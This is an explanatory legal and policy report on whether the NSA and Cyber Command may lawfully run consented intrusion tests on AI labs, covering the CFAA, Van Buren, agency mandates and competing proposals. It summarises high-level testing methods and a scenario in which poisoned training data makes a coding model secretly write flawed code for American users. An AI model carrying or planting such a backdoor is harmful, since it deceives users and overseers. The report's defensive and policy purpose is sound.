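# Legal authority for US intelligence and military cyber units to test private AI companies

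## The agencies, the kind of test and the legal questions

The United States government employs some of the world's most capable hackers. Many work for the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence from communications and computers, or for Cyber Command, the military command for operations in computer networks. Their targets are mostly foreign. Foreign spies now target the private American companies that develop the most capable AI models (called "AI labs" here and often "frontier developers" in bills). Some researchers have proposed that the government's hackers try to break into the labs first, with the labs' agreement, so that the labs can fix any weaknesses the hackers find.

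Whether US intelligence and military cyber units may test private AI companies depends on several areas of law: the hacking statutes, the laws that define each agency's job, the limits on what information intelligence agencies may keep about Americans, and the rules on who pays when a government test breaks something. The question is also part of a wider debate, which RAND has described, over whether and how the government should promote stronger security at private AI developers.

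### What an intrusion test involves

An intrusion test, also called a penetration test or red-team exercise, is an agreed attempt to break into an organisation's networks or premises to find weaknesses. It starts with a signed test agreement, known as the "rules of engagement", which sets the scope, dates, permitted methods, emergency contacts and liability.

Testers at an AI lab usually aim to get the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them has the model. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo lists many ways an attack could start, including planted portable devices, compromised suppliers, bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired as an employee. The list also includes armed break-in and military takeover, which no test would reproduce.

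Testers often begin with a convincing email that tricks an engineer into giving up a password. From that engineer's account, they map the internal network, collect more passwords and keys, and get into accounts with wider permissions. The weights are kept in storage, in checkpoints (copies saved during training), and on the machines that answer customers' queries, and the testers need to reach only one of these places. They can prove they reached the weights without taking them, for instance by copying a harmless marker file that the lab has placed beside them. Afterwards, the testers report how they got in, the lab fixes the flaws, and a careful lab has the testers try again.

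*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes the most demanding version of the test, in which the agreement would permit malicious code, malware, deception of staff, real or simulated human spying, and attempts to break into the buildings. Without permission, nearly all of these methods would be crimes or civil wrongs. The paper recommends that the lab's security staff sometimes not be told a test is under way, since it is partly a test of whether they notice. It also recommends that testers probe things a conventional team might miss, such as the systems that serve the model and whether the lab's internal AI tools, once compromised, would speed up an attacker. It suggests deadlines for repairs, such as two weeks for urgent flaws.

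Some people want testers as skilled as a foreign state's because a foreign state is the attacker they fear most. The NSA says that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI companies, according to Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*. There is less public evidence of actual losses. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* cites a 2023 compromise of OpenAI's internal messaging system and 2024 trade-secret charges against a former Google employee, but neither is a known case of a foreign service breaking into a lab's network. It has stronger evidence of foreign states' skill, since Chinese operations have breached Microsoft, the State Department and American telephone companies. Gekker and colleagues argue that labs can generally buy tests that imitate lesser attackers,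 but that no commercial service can fully simulate the best-resourced states. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells such tests to labs, and they disclose that their proposals could enlarge its market. They propose giving testers a head start, with insider passwords and network access that imitates the use of unknown software flaws, which would not obviously require government hackers. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, do recommend using government hackers, in exercises where teams from the intelligence agencies test the security of AI infrastructure while private firms try to poison the models.

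### Why a model evaluation is something else

A model evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. The evaluator gives the model tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, and scores the results. The evaluator does not attack the company's defences. Most of what the White House ordered on AI testing in 2026 concerns evaluations, and news reports about "testing AI companies" are usually about evaluations too.

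The main example is President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA to build classified benchmarks of models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out reading these provisions as creating a mandatory licence. However, Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that a developer can decline to hand over access but cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment.

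The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 pre-deployment evaluations by May, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm alert, overlooks this work when it presents the order as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. A later letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that CAISI had been instructed to stop publishing its findings.

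Some of the confusion comes from the word "access". The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wants access to "all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) lists what that could mean: using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving access for security testing of classified networks. None of these involves entering the developer's network. The NSA has also been trying out versions of Anthropic's Mythos model as a tool for testing the defences of US military networks.

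"Red team" is just as ambiguous, because cybersecurity testers and AI testers both use the term. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) draws on a review of published exercises by both kinds of team. No cyber red team in the review had exploited an AI component. All the AI red teams had, but none reported the scanning and network break-in that make up most of an intrusion test.

The nearest thing to an official invitation is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June. In it, the president told the NSA, the Defense Department (which the 2026 orders call the Department of War), the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced AI. These may include "joint AI red-team exercises", a phrase the memorandum doesn't define. It could cover only attempts to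 make a model misbehave, or it could also cover break-ins. The context favours the broader reading, since the aim is to protect the technology from theft and the same sentence mentions the physical and cyber security of data centres. The memorandum shows that the president wants such partnerships, but it takes effect only "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations", so the legal power and the money have to come from somewhere else.

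The June executive order does not help on that point. It mentions the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, only once, when it instructs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

### The agencies

The NSA has two main missions. It collects foreign communications and data, known as signals intelligence, and it helps to protect national security systems, the government information systems used for intelligence, military or classified work. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) restated the director's defensive role, including a power to examine those systems for weaknesses after notifying the agency that owns or operates them. An AI lab's ordinary commercial network is not a national security system, and how far the NSA's mandate extends beyond such systems is a separate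 question. The agency's AI Security Center is its channel for the partnerships in NSPM-11. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*, reported a planned reorganisation with five mission centres, expected to begin in October.

Cyber Command is a combatant command, one of the joint headquarters through which the United States runs military operations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), its main force has 133 teams. Some track and block foreign attackers, some support military operations overseas, and others provide analysis and planning. The Cyber Protection Teams defend the military's own networks and priority missions, so their work comes closest to testing a friendly network.

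The armed services supply these people and have their own cyber headquarters: Army Cyber Command, the Navy's Fleet Cyber Command, the 16th Air Force and Marine Corps Forces Cyberspace Command. Not every military hacker answers to Cyber Command. Under the U.S. Code's *Unified combatant command for cyber operations*, section 167b of Title 10, forces that the Pentagon has not assigned to Cyber Command stay with other combatant commands or with their own service. A lab that wanted military testers would therefore have to find out which command or service controlled them.

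One officer leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, an arrangement called the "dual hat". Officials have argued about it since the command's creation, and Trump nearly ended it in the last days of his first term. The Record's *Trump signs defense bill allocating millions for Cyber Command* reports that the 2026 defence policy act effectively preserves it by barring the Pentagon from spending money to reduce the commander's responsibilities. Trump nominated Lieutenant General Joshua Rudd to hold both posts.

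The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is a civilian agency in the Department of Homeland Security. It issues binding cybersecurity directives to civilian federal agencies and helps the operators of critical infrastructure, meaning systems so vital that their loss would harm national security, the economy or public health. Homeland Security leads the federal government's work on protecting such infrastructure. According to the Congressional Research Service, military cyber forces may deploy after a major attack on it only when someone with the authority directs them to. So when a private US company needs federal help with its defences, that help usually comes from a civilian department, and anyone proposing to send the NSA or Cyber Command instead has to explain why.

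### Title 10 and Title 50

Government lawyers sort this work by the title of the US Code (the collected federal statutes) that authorises it. Title 10 authority is the power to act as part of the armed forces, and Title 50 authority is the power to act as an intelligence agency. The choice affects who may give the order, whose budget pays and which congressional committees are told about it.

The choice can determine who approves and oversees an operation abroad. A covert action, meaning an operation to influence events in another country while hiding the American role, falls under Title 50. The president must approve it in a written finding, and the intelligence committees must receive notice. "Traditional military activities" are exempt from that procedure, and Congress added clandestine military operations in cyberspace to the exempt category in the defence act for 2019. Two teams could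 therefore plant the same code on the same foreign server, one under a presidential finding and the other under military orders, with the armed services committees overseeing the second.

Congress set the same limit in section 167b, Cyber Command's general charter. Under subsection (e), the section does not authorize any activity that would require notice to the intelligence committees if the Defense Department carried it out as an intelligence activity. The limit applies even if the command does not call the activity intelligence.

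Cyber Command has its headquarters alongside the NSA at Fort Meade in Maryland, and the two work closely under one leader. Which title of the US Code applies depends on the capacity in which that leader gives the order, the purpose of the work and the source of its funding. A specialist could do intelligence work for the NSA one month and, at the same desk, a military task for Cyber Command the next, under different rules.

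The two labels are shorthand, and they fit a domestic test badly. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, and its defensive mission is not intelligence collection. A test done in the United States at a company's invitation is neither a covert action nor an operation against an enemy. Even after choosing a title as the body of law to search, a lawyer still has to find a provision in it that covers the test.

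### An invited test, and what it has to pass

A hypothetical AI lab invites a joint NSA and Cyber Command team to spend three weeks trying to reach its model's weights. The lab keeps some of the weights on its own machines and some on servers rented from a cloud company. The rented servers also hold customers' conversations with the model. The lab's chief executive is willing to sign a test agreement, but the lawyers on each side have to answer six questions before anyone sends the first deceptive email.

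1. Does a law forbid the act? The CFAA, 18 U.S.C. 1030, makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation. Other statutes protect private communications, and trespass law protects the buildings.

2. Does consent lift the prohibition? The lab can open its own systems to the team. It does not own the cloud company's servers, and its customers have not agreed to let government hackers near their conversations.

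3. Does each agency have mission authority, meaning a law or order that makes the activity part of its job? The lab's signature cannot supply this. For the military half of the team the search begins with section 394 of Title 10, on military cyber operations.

4. Is there money for it? An agency may spend its funds only on the purposes for which Congress provided them, and three weeks of scarce specialists' time is spending even if the lab receives no bill.

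5. What may the testers do with the information they see? Some of the customers will be US persons, a category that includes citizens, permanent residents and companies incorporated in the United States. Intelligence agencies work under special limits when they collect, keep or share information about them.

6. Who pays for damage? If the team knocks the lab's service offline, or a tool spreads into another tenant's part of the cloud, somebody bears the loss. A private testing firm would negotiate an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses or the claims made against it. A federal agency is much less free to make one.

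A private testing firm would also face some of these questions, chiefly those of prohibition, consent and damage. Unlike a private firm, however, an agency needs a statute to make testing its business, even if the lab is eager to be tested. A joint team adds a further difficulty, because the NSA and Cyber Command share a commander but not their legal powers. Each needs its own mission authority and its own money. If an NSA employee copies a customer's conversation and passes it to a Cyber Command colleague on the same team, the lawyers have to ask whether the NSA employee was allowed to collect it and whether the colleague was allowed to receive it.

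## Four views on whether government hackers may test AI companies

People who want government hackers to test AI labs have written a lot about skill and secrecy but very little about law. Readers have to piece together the legal positions from their proposals, Defense Department rules, a 2012 fight in Congress over who should defend civilian networks, and recent writing on what a president can require of AI companies.

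Some people think existing law lets intelligence and military cyber units test an AI company that consents. Others read the law more narrowly and think it allows a test only if the company has a government contract or a civilian agency asks for the help. A third view is that Congress should act first. A fourth group, which includes civil-liberties organizations, wants civilian agencies or private auditors to do the testing, with the NSA and the military excluded or at least not in charge.

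### A willing company and existing law

Banerjee and Aarne worry more about tampering than theft. In a scenario they set in 2028, Chinese operatives trick engineers at an AI company into giving up their passwords, work out how the company filters its training data, and fill public code repositories with material that gets past the filters. The company's next coding model then writes slightly flawed software whenever it recognises an American customer. Banks and government agencies use the model for nine months before anyone notices.

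An attack like that takes skill at breaking into networks and skill at corrupting models, and few teams have both. Banerjee and Aarne would therefore split the exercise. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to reach a lab's training data, computing clusters and development systems. Private firms such as Gray Swan AI and Trail of Bits would start with some access and try to corrupt a model. They would attack copies of the training systems, because damage to a real training run could waste millions of dollars of computing. The proposal includes no such precaution for the intelligence teams, who would presumably work on the lab's live network, which holds customer data. The government would classify the results and pass anonymised lessons to the other participating companies.

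The proposal leaves open whether Homeland Security, the Defense Department or the intelligence community should run the programme. The choice matters legally because each has its own powers, and the proposal names no statute for any of them. The proposal's precedent is Eligible Receiver, a 1997 Defense Department exercise in which an NSA team simulated attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure.

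*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, gives fuller reasons for wanting government testers in particular. Some government teams can draw on classified reports of how Chinese and Russian operators work. They can also spend longer on a test. A CISA team spent about eight months on one civilian agency, whereas the commercial firms whose websites the researchers checked typically finish in two or three months. Defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure can already get government tests free, and the study recommends extending the offer to AI labs.

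Mitch and colleagues expect labs to hesitate because the labs must protect trade secrets and customers' privacy, a test might disrupt their service, and giving the government a list of their weaknesses might bring more scrutiny. The researchers suggest starting with a "purple team" exercise, in which the attackers work openly alongside the lab's defenders. They also warn that testers are in short supply because demand across the Defense Department is high and CISA's red team lost staff as a result of the government efficiency reviews of early 2025.

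These are all practical obstacles. Mitch and colleagues say that the responsible agency would need new legal authority before it could run a new kind of government background check on lab employees. They don't say this about the tests, which suggests that they think existing law is enough.

Nevo's proposal is the most extensive of the four. The NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would lead quarterly "live-fire" exercises against strategically important AI systems, using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords. The lab would have to fix critical flaws quickly. Nevo's reason for involving these agencies is that commercial testers can't reproduce a state's most advanced techniques. Nevo mentions that screening lab employees might require changes in the law, but doesn't discuss what law would cover the exercises.

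*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, May 2026) comes closest to a legal argument for relying on consent, though it addresses a different question, whether the president could make AI labs submit their models for vetting before release. Ball and Frazier found no clear power to do so and proposed a voluntary arrangement.

They consider three statutes that might let the government compel testing. They quickly dismiss the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, because courts would probably not read either as covering reviews of American companies' models. They spend longer on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed so that the government could get what it needed from industry in an emergency. President Biden relied on it in 2023 to require AI model testing, in an order that President Trump rescinded in 2025. Title I of the act lets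 the president direct companies to accept defence contracts and put them first. Title III covers loans and grants for making critical materials. Title VII contains various supporting powers, including one to gather information from companies by taking testimony or inspecting their "books, records and properties".

A government lawyer might try to stretch "properties" to include a computer network. Ball and Frazier would probably disagree, since they read the power as a tool for finding weak points in supply chains. They also think no part of the act clearly covers forcing a company to hand over a model. They call their review preliminary, and it doesn't consider export controls or the government's leverage as a customer.

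Under Ball and Frazier's voluntary plan, a lab would give its model to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, two or three weeks before release. If CAISI found that the model could expose others to serious cyberattacks, it would tell CISA. CISA's director could then decide that a significant incident was likely to occur imminently, which would make a federal fund available for vulnerability assessments, threat hunting and similar help for public and private organisations. Ball and Frazier think labs would agree to the plan because a lab that skipped testing would be blamed if attacks followed. They also think a short, fixed testing period is better for labs than a compulsory review. CISA would have to promise to handle what it learned as carefully as it handles reports of software flaws.

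This supports intrusion tests only in part. A company may agree to things the government can't order it to do, but the plan also depends on giving each task to an agency whose job already includes it. Ball and Frazier can point to CAISI's existing evaluations and to CISA's powers under the Homeland Security Act. Anyone who wanted to use the NSA or Cyber Command would have to find the equivalent for them, and none of the proposals for government intrusion tests does that.

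It is also unclear how freely a lab could consent. The White House worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the details of the voluntary tests of models' hacking ability, according to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. President Trump had refused to sign an earlier draft of the order behind the tests, which would have asked for access 90 days before release instead of 30. But a developer can't contest the NSA's "covered" label. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank. "You can decline the program," Koopman wrote. "You can't decline the label." If the NSA later asked to test a lab's network, the lab's executives might reasonably wonder what would happen if they refused.

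### A contract or a civilian agency's request

The narrower position is a reading of the law based on Defense Department rules and officials' statements, and it has no well-known advocate. Under this reading, a lab's invitation alone doesn't authorize the NSA or the military to work on the lab's network. The testing must be connected either to their own existing work, through a contract, or to the work of a civilian agency that has asked for their help.

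The military's own testers mostly work on the Department of Defense's networks. The department's instruction governing them, *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (2024), applies to teams that the NSA has certified and Cyber Command has accredited to operate across those networks. Even there, teams need permission from the officials responsible for the network in question, and Cyber Command's commander must explicitly authorise one part of the department to use its team on another part's network. The instruction doesn't cover an AI lab's commercial network, so a military team couldn't rely on it to enter one. It doesn't prohibit entry either, but leaves the matter to other law.

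Contractors are in a different position. An older Department of Defense instruction, in an edition archived in 2012, covered "readiness testing" of security. Testing the department's own systems needed written approval from a senior official, while testing a contractor's organisation needed both that approval and the approval of the contractor's chief executive.

It makes sense to treat contractors separately, because a company that builds a weapon or stores military plans holds things the government has to protect. Helping to secure its network is arguably part of the Defense Department's ordinary work. The same argument doesn't apply to a lab that only sells a chatbot to the public.

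For a lab with no defence contract, the connection could come through the Department of Homeland Security. The American Civil Liberties Union's commentary *Keep Domestic Cybersecurity Efforts in Civilian Hands* (2012) describes a memorandum, signed by Homeland Security and the NSA in 2010, that lets the NSA give the department any assistance, or access to its capabilities, that the department needs for its cybersecurity responsibilities. At a conference in February 2012, Eric Rosenbach, then a senior Pentagon official for cyber policy, said a foreign intelligence agency shouldn't be the one to focus on domestic networks, but he described the Pentagon and the NSA as "more the supporting effort."

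A request from Homeland Security would therefore provide the purpose for the test, and NSA staff would carry it out. But an agreement between two agencies can't give either one powers that Congress hasn't granted it. Homeland Security would need its own authority to test the lab, and the NSA would need authority to lend its staff for that purpose.

Banerjee and Aarne's plan relies only on consent at first, then moves towards contracts. One or two major AI companies would volunteer in the first year, a pilot to work out procedures and build trust. Two or three more would volunteer in the second. By the third year, participation could become mandatory for every frontier developer that had been designated as critical infrastructure or held federal contracts above a dollar value the plan doesn't specify.

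A contractor that didn't want NSA testers could give up the contract and lose the revenue. A company can't give up a designation in the same way, so a mandatory test triggered by designation would look much more like regulation and would need a law that explicitly authorized it.

*Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, also relies on contracts. It proposes a $250 million pilot to test whether attackers could plant hidden behaviour in a lab's models. The Commerce and Defense departments would set up a joint office by signing a memorandum of agreement. About 80 percent of the work would go to outside organisations, including the labs, partly through "other transactions", flexible agreements that avoid much of the usual procurement law. The red teams would also come mostly from outside government, so the plan avoids many of the difficulties of using government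 hackers. However, it shows how a lab could become a partner with signed obligations before anyone tested its models.

Contracts have a serious limitation here, which Mitch and colleagues mention in a footnote. Federal agencies can use several leading models through government-approved cloud services. A developer can therefore sell to the government without applying the full set of federal security controls to the network where it builds its models. A contract for the cloud service might let the government test the copy of the model hosted there, but not the network that holds the original weights.

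### An act of Congress first

In *Cyberspace*, an article she wrote as a law student, Picard (2015) argues that Congress should revise the CFAA and pass a general law defining the military's role in cyberspace. The CFAA has an exception for law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but on her reading it doesn't cover people who act only under military authority. She recommends adding an exception for military operations and returning the act to its original purpose of protecting government computers and sensitive government information.

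She is most concerned about the individual hacker. The CFAA lets people sue over losses from a violation, and following orders may be no defence. Her main authority for that is *Little v. Barreme*, an 1804 Supreme Court case. Congress had allowed the navy to seize certain ships sailing to French ports, but the president's orders also covered ships coming from them. A captain who followed the orders and seized a ship coming from a French port had to pay damages himself, because the orders couldn't make the seizure lawful when the statute hadn't allowed it.

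The case is a warning against relying on a presidential memorandum. NSPM-11 applies only as far as existing law allows, so it might offer little protection to a Cyber Command specialist who damaged a cloud company's servers during one of the memorandum's "joint AI red-team exercises". But Picard was writing about military cyber operations in general, many of which target computers whose owners would never agree. The CFAA punishes access without authorisation, so the owner's permission removes much of the problem she describes. Her argument for a statute is strongest where that permission does not apply, for example when a tester strays onto somebody else's machine.

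Mitch and colleagues suggest legislation for a different purpose, as one of four options. The law would create a security regulator inside the Commerce Department and sort developers into tiers by how much computation they use in training. Developers in the top tier, above 10^26 arithmetic operations, would have to undergo government penetration tests, which NSA or CISA teams could carry out. The testers would report to the regulator, which would tell the lab what to improve, so the NSA could do the break-in without deciding what happened to the lab afterwards.

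The researchers rate this law high for security and for the likelihood that companies would comply, but low for sparing industry a burden. They give voluntary cooperation the opposite rating on all three. These ratings are judgements based on interviews and on case studies of industries such as nuclear power and chemicals. The reasoning is plausible, because the labs with the weakest defences may be the least willing to let the NSA discover their weaknesses.

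Ball and Frazier don't want a new law, but their legal argument can be used to argue for one. If they are right that the president lacks a clear power to compel testing, someone who wants to test an unwilling lab has to go to Congress or find some form of leverage. They say their voluntary plan needs no new law, and they recommend it to labs as the best way to avoid a mandatory one.

None of these writers claims that Congress must pass a law before the government can test a willing lab. That stronger claim is again an interpretation of the law. Its supporters could point out that one statute would settle the questions of mission, money, data and damage. Opponents could reply that Congress is slow. It spent much of 2012 debating which agencies should deal with private companies about cybersecurity, a closely related question, and the main Senate bill failed.

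### Civilian agencies or private auditors

The 2012 fight began over the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act (CISPA), which would have let companies share information about cyber threats with the government. The House of Representatives approved it on 26 April. The ACLU objected that the bill would allow military agencies, including the NSA, to collect records of Americans' everyday internet use. It argued that the military isn't permitted to spy on Americans, and that even after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress had never let the NSA operate on the internet without at least some oversight from courts and Congress.

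The Obama administration also favoured civilian control. In May 2011 it proposed its own bill, which put Homeland Security in the lead. Officials from the Defense Department and the NSA approved it, according to the ACLU's *Cybersecurity and Civil Liberties*, a briefing paper for Congress. The administration also moved a programme that shared classified threat information with defence contractors from the Pentagon to Homeland Security. When it threatened to veto CISPA, it complained that the bill "effectively treats domestic cybersecurity as an intelligence activity". Representatives Jan Schakowsky and Bennie Thompson offered amendments to keep the collection of information in civilian agencies, but the House Rules Committee didn't allow a vote on them.

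The other side's best argument, reported in Nextgov's *Cyber Bill Wouldn't Change NSA Power-Sharing Agreement* (2012), was that the Defense Department had better technology and more money for the job than Homeland Security. Janet Napolitano, the Homeland Security secretary, still wanted her own department to lead. Senator Susan Collins, a Republican who had co-written the main Senate bill, joined the heads of the NSA and the ACLU on a panel in October 2012. *NSA, ACLU leaders weigh in on cybersecurity, privacy protection* (2012) reported that she said Homeland Security officially led on civilian defence but most of the technical knowledge was at the Defense Department.

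By then the Senate had voted against moving forward with its bill, according to the ACLU's *Senate Votes Down Improved Cybersecurity Bill*. The sponsors had revised the bill over the summer so that companies' information would go to civilian agencies and not to the NSA or other parts of the military. They had also added annual reports on who received the information and what they did with it.

Critics and officials agreed on some points in 2013. At a House hearing in March, the ACLU's Michelle Richardson said that the everyday cybercrime affecting most Americans does "not merit a military response". In *Intel Officials Admit "Cyber Pearl Harbor" Unlikely Soon*, the ACLU noted with relief that General Keith Alexander, who ran both the NSA and Cyber Command, also called Homeland Security the lead for domestic cybersecurity. Inside Defense reported that Michael McCaul, the committee's Republican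 chairman, told reporters Richardson's concerns were legitimate and praised Alexander's idea of Homeland Security as the "interface" with private companies. But nobody had written down exactly what the NSA would do under this arrangement. In *DHS Releases Cybersecurity Report, NSA Role Remains Murky* (2014), the Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that a federal privacy assessment and a new cybersecurity framework had both failed to clarify it.

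CISPA would have created a continuing flow of information from many companies, whereas a test that an AI lab invites lasts a few weeks and has a written scope. But the testers might see customers' private conversations with the model, which is close to what the ACLU feared. Most congressional oversight of the NSA also comes from the intelligence committees, which usually meet behind closed doors, so the public might never learn what the testers saw.

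The ACLU objected only to letting the NSA deal with companies and collect Americans' data directly. It pointed out that civilian leadership wouldn't stop Homeland Security from using the NSA's expertise, and cited the 2010 memorandum as proof that the department could already get it. The ACLU might have accepted an NSA specialist on loan to a CISA team, with no right to take data back to the NSA.

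In 2026 the dispute returned as an argument over who should evaluate AI models. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI model testing* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over the work, and inferred that the administration preferred the intelligence agencies. Defense One also described months of internal deliberation among officials about the NSA's role in AI before the agency spoke publicly in August about its talks with AI companies.

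People who prefer the Commerce Department can point to its existing relationships. Microsoft agreed in May to let CAISI's scientists test its systems "in ways that probe unexpected behaviors", according to Insurance Journal (2026). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a taskforce on AI and national security that CAISI leads. The taskforce includes the NSA and by May had participants from more than ten agencies. The civilian side wanted roughly this arrangement in 2012, with a civilian office in charge and the NSA contributing. But CAISI's experience is in evaluating models, and it would need new people to break into networks.

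Secrecy is another complaint. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the June executive order lets the NSA's director both set the standard for a "covered" model and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Liu would bring in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory but leave the final decision to federal agencies. These centres have secure facilities and already work with the agencies, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Liu's proposal is for model benchmarks, but the same centres might be a sensible compromise for intrusion tests.

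*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes relying mainly on private auditors. These auditors would get access to a lab's confidential information, check its claims about safety and security, and examine the whole organisation, including how well it protects its models from theft. The paper argues against letting companies assess themselves and against depending entirely on governments to have the expertise, staff and speed to do it. It proposes accreditation for auditors and a nonprofit body to supervise them, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It notes that companies already share sensitive information with penetration testers under controlled terms. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the voluntary vetting plan, is one of many contributors, though the paper says they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

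Private auditing avoids most of the legal problems, since an auditor needs a contract with the lab but not a mission from Congress. However, auditors may be unable to attack as the best-resourced states would, a limitation Gekker and colleagues concede for commercial testing in general. An auditor could confirm that a lab's defences match its promises without knowing whether those defences would stop Chinese intelligence.

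### Where the views part

The main legal disagreement is over what a company's consent permits. Those who think consent is enough assume that the agency already has the authority to do the testing. The NSA's or Cyber Command's lawyers could confirm this by naming a provision that makes testing private networks part of the agency's job. Those who hold the narrower reading would want a clause in a defence contract, or a written request from Homeland Security for help with a particular lab. Picard would want legislation that covers the team's military members, because a lawyer's opinion might not protect them from lawsuits.

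Civil-liberties groups care more about who is in charge and where the data goes. Judging by their stated positions, they could probably accept a test that CISA ran, with NSA specialists under its direction and a ban on taking customers' information away. Nevo wants the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA to lead, and might doubt that these agencies would lend their most valuable methods to a team someone else controlled. If the NSA did lend staff, the terms, including which tools they could bring, would show whether that doubt is justified.

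The need for government hackers is partly a factual question that an AI lab could help answer. The lab could hire a good commercial team, give it insiders' passwords as a head start, and later let a government team try to reach the same model weights. If both teams got in by similar routes, there would be much less reason to involve the NSA. If the government team found routes that the commercial team had missed, supporters of private auditing would have to explain how their auditors would find them. People who object on principle to soldiers and spies working on domestic networks would not be satisfied by either result.

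If a lab refuses to be tested, Banerjee and Aarne would eventually require testing through its federal contracts or a designation. Under the law that Mitch and colleagues sketch, a regulator would require it. Ball and Frazier would ask for a statute that plainly supports the demand, and they didn't find one among the three they examined.

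## What a company's consent makes lawful

The CFAA has no exception for penetration testing, but testers rarely need one because its main offences require a lack of authorization. With the owner's permission, a tester can lawfully do things that might otherwise lead to prison. Whether a test is lawful therefore depends largely on who gave the permission and what it covers.

### The offences a test would otherwise commit

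The main offence of breaking into a computer is in subsection (a)(2) of the U.S. Code's *Title 18 § 1030*. A person commits it by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, or by exceeding authorized access, and so obtaining information from a "protected computer". That term covers any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, including computers abroad, so a lab's laptops, storage servers and training machines would all qualify. A first offence carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the information is worth more than $5,000, as the weights of a leading model surely are.

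In the running example, each time the joint NSA and Cyber Command team logged in with an engineer's password and read a file, it would meet every part of this definition except the lack of authorization, because the lab had given permission. Attempts are also crimes, so the lab has to sign that permission before the team's first try.

Section 1030(a)(5) deals with damage, which the statute defines as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A tester who switches off an alarm or alters a log might cause damage in this sense even if nothing breaks. The section contains three offences:

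- Subparagraph (A) covers someone who knowingly sends a program or command and intentionally causes damage without authorization.
- Subparagraph (B) covers someone who intentionally enters a computer without authorization and recklessly causes damage.
- Subparagraph (C) covers someone who intentionally enters without authorization and causes both damage and loss, even without being reckless.

Permission to enter rules out an offence under (B) or (C). If the team carelessly crashes a storage server that the lab had opened to it, neither offence applies because the access was authorized. But under (A), the lab must have authorized the damage itself. If the agreement lets the team into the network but doesn't mention alarms, a tester who deliberately disables one could violate (A). A careful agreement therefore lists the changes the testers may make.

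The risk is greatest on a machine the team had no permission to enter, because (C) doesn't require carelessness. The access must still be intentional. A tester who mistypes an address and reaches a stranger's server probably hasn't committed a crime, but may have if they notice the mistake and keep exploring.

### What counts as authorized

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a police database for a licence plate in return for about $5,000. The request was part of an FBI sting. He used his own valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him of exceeding authorized access, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction by six votes to three.

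Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, described the test as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". A person either may or may not enter a computer, or a particular part of it such as a folder or database. Van Buren was allowed into the database, so his motive for looking didn't matter. The government had argued that an employee could lawfully open a folder in the morning to prepare for a meeting, yet commit a crime by opening it in the afternoon to help with a job application to a competitor. Barrett replied that this would make criminals of millions of people who break their employers' computer rules. In dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas relied on property law, under which a valet may park a customer's car but not take it for a joyride.

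An intrusion test is an unusual case for the gates approach because testers are supposed to get through gates that are closed to them. The lab leaves its passwords and firewalls on, and the team's permission to get past them comes from the signed agreement.

If the agreement covers the lab's storage servers but not its payroll system, breaking into payroll is unauthorized access on any likely reading of Van Buren. If the agreement also bans deceptive phone calls, and a tester uses one to get a password for the storage servers, she has broken the agreement, but it is harder to say whether she has also violated the CFAA. The Supreme Court left open, in a footnote to Van Buren, whether only technical barriers matter or whether limits in contracts and policies matter too.

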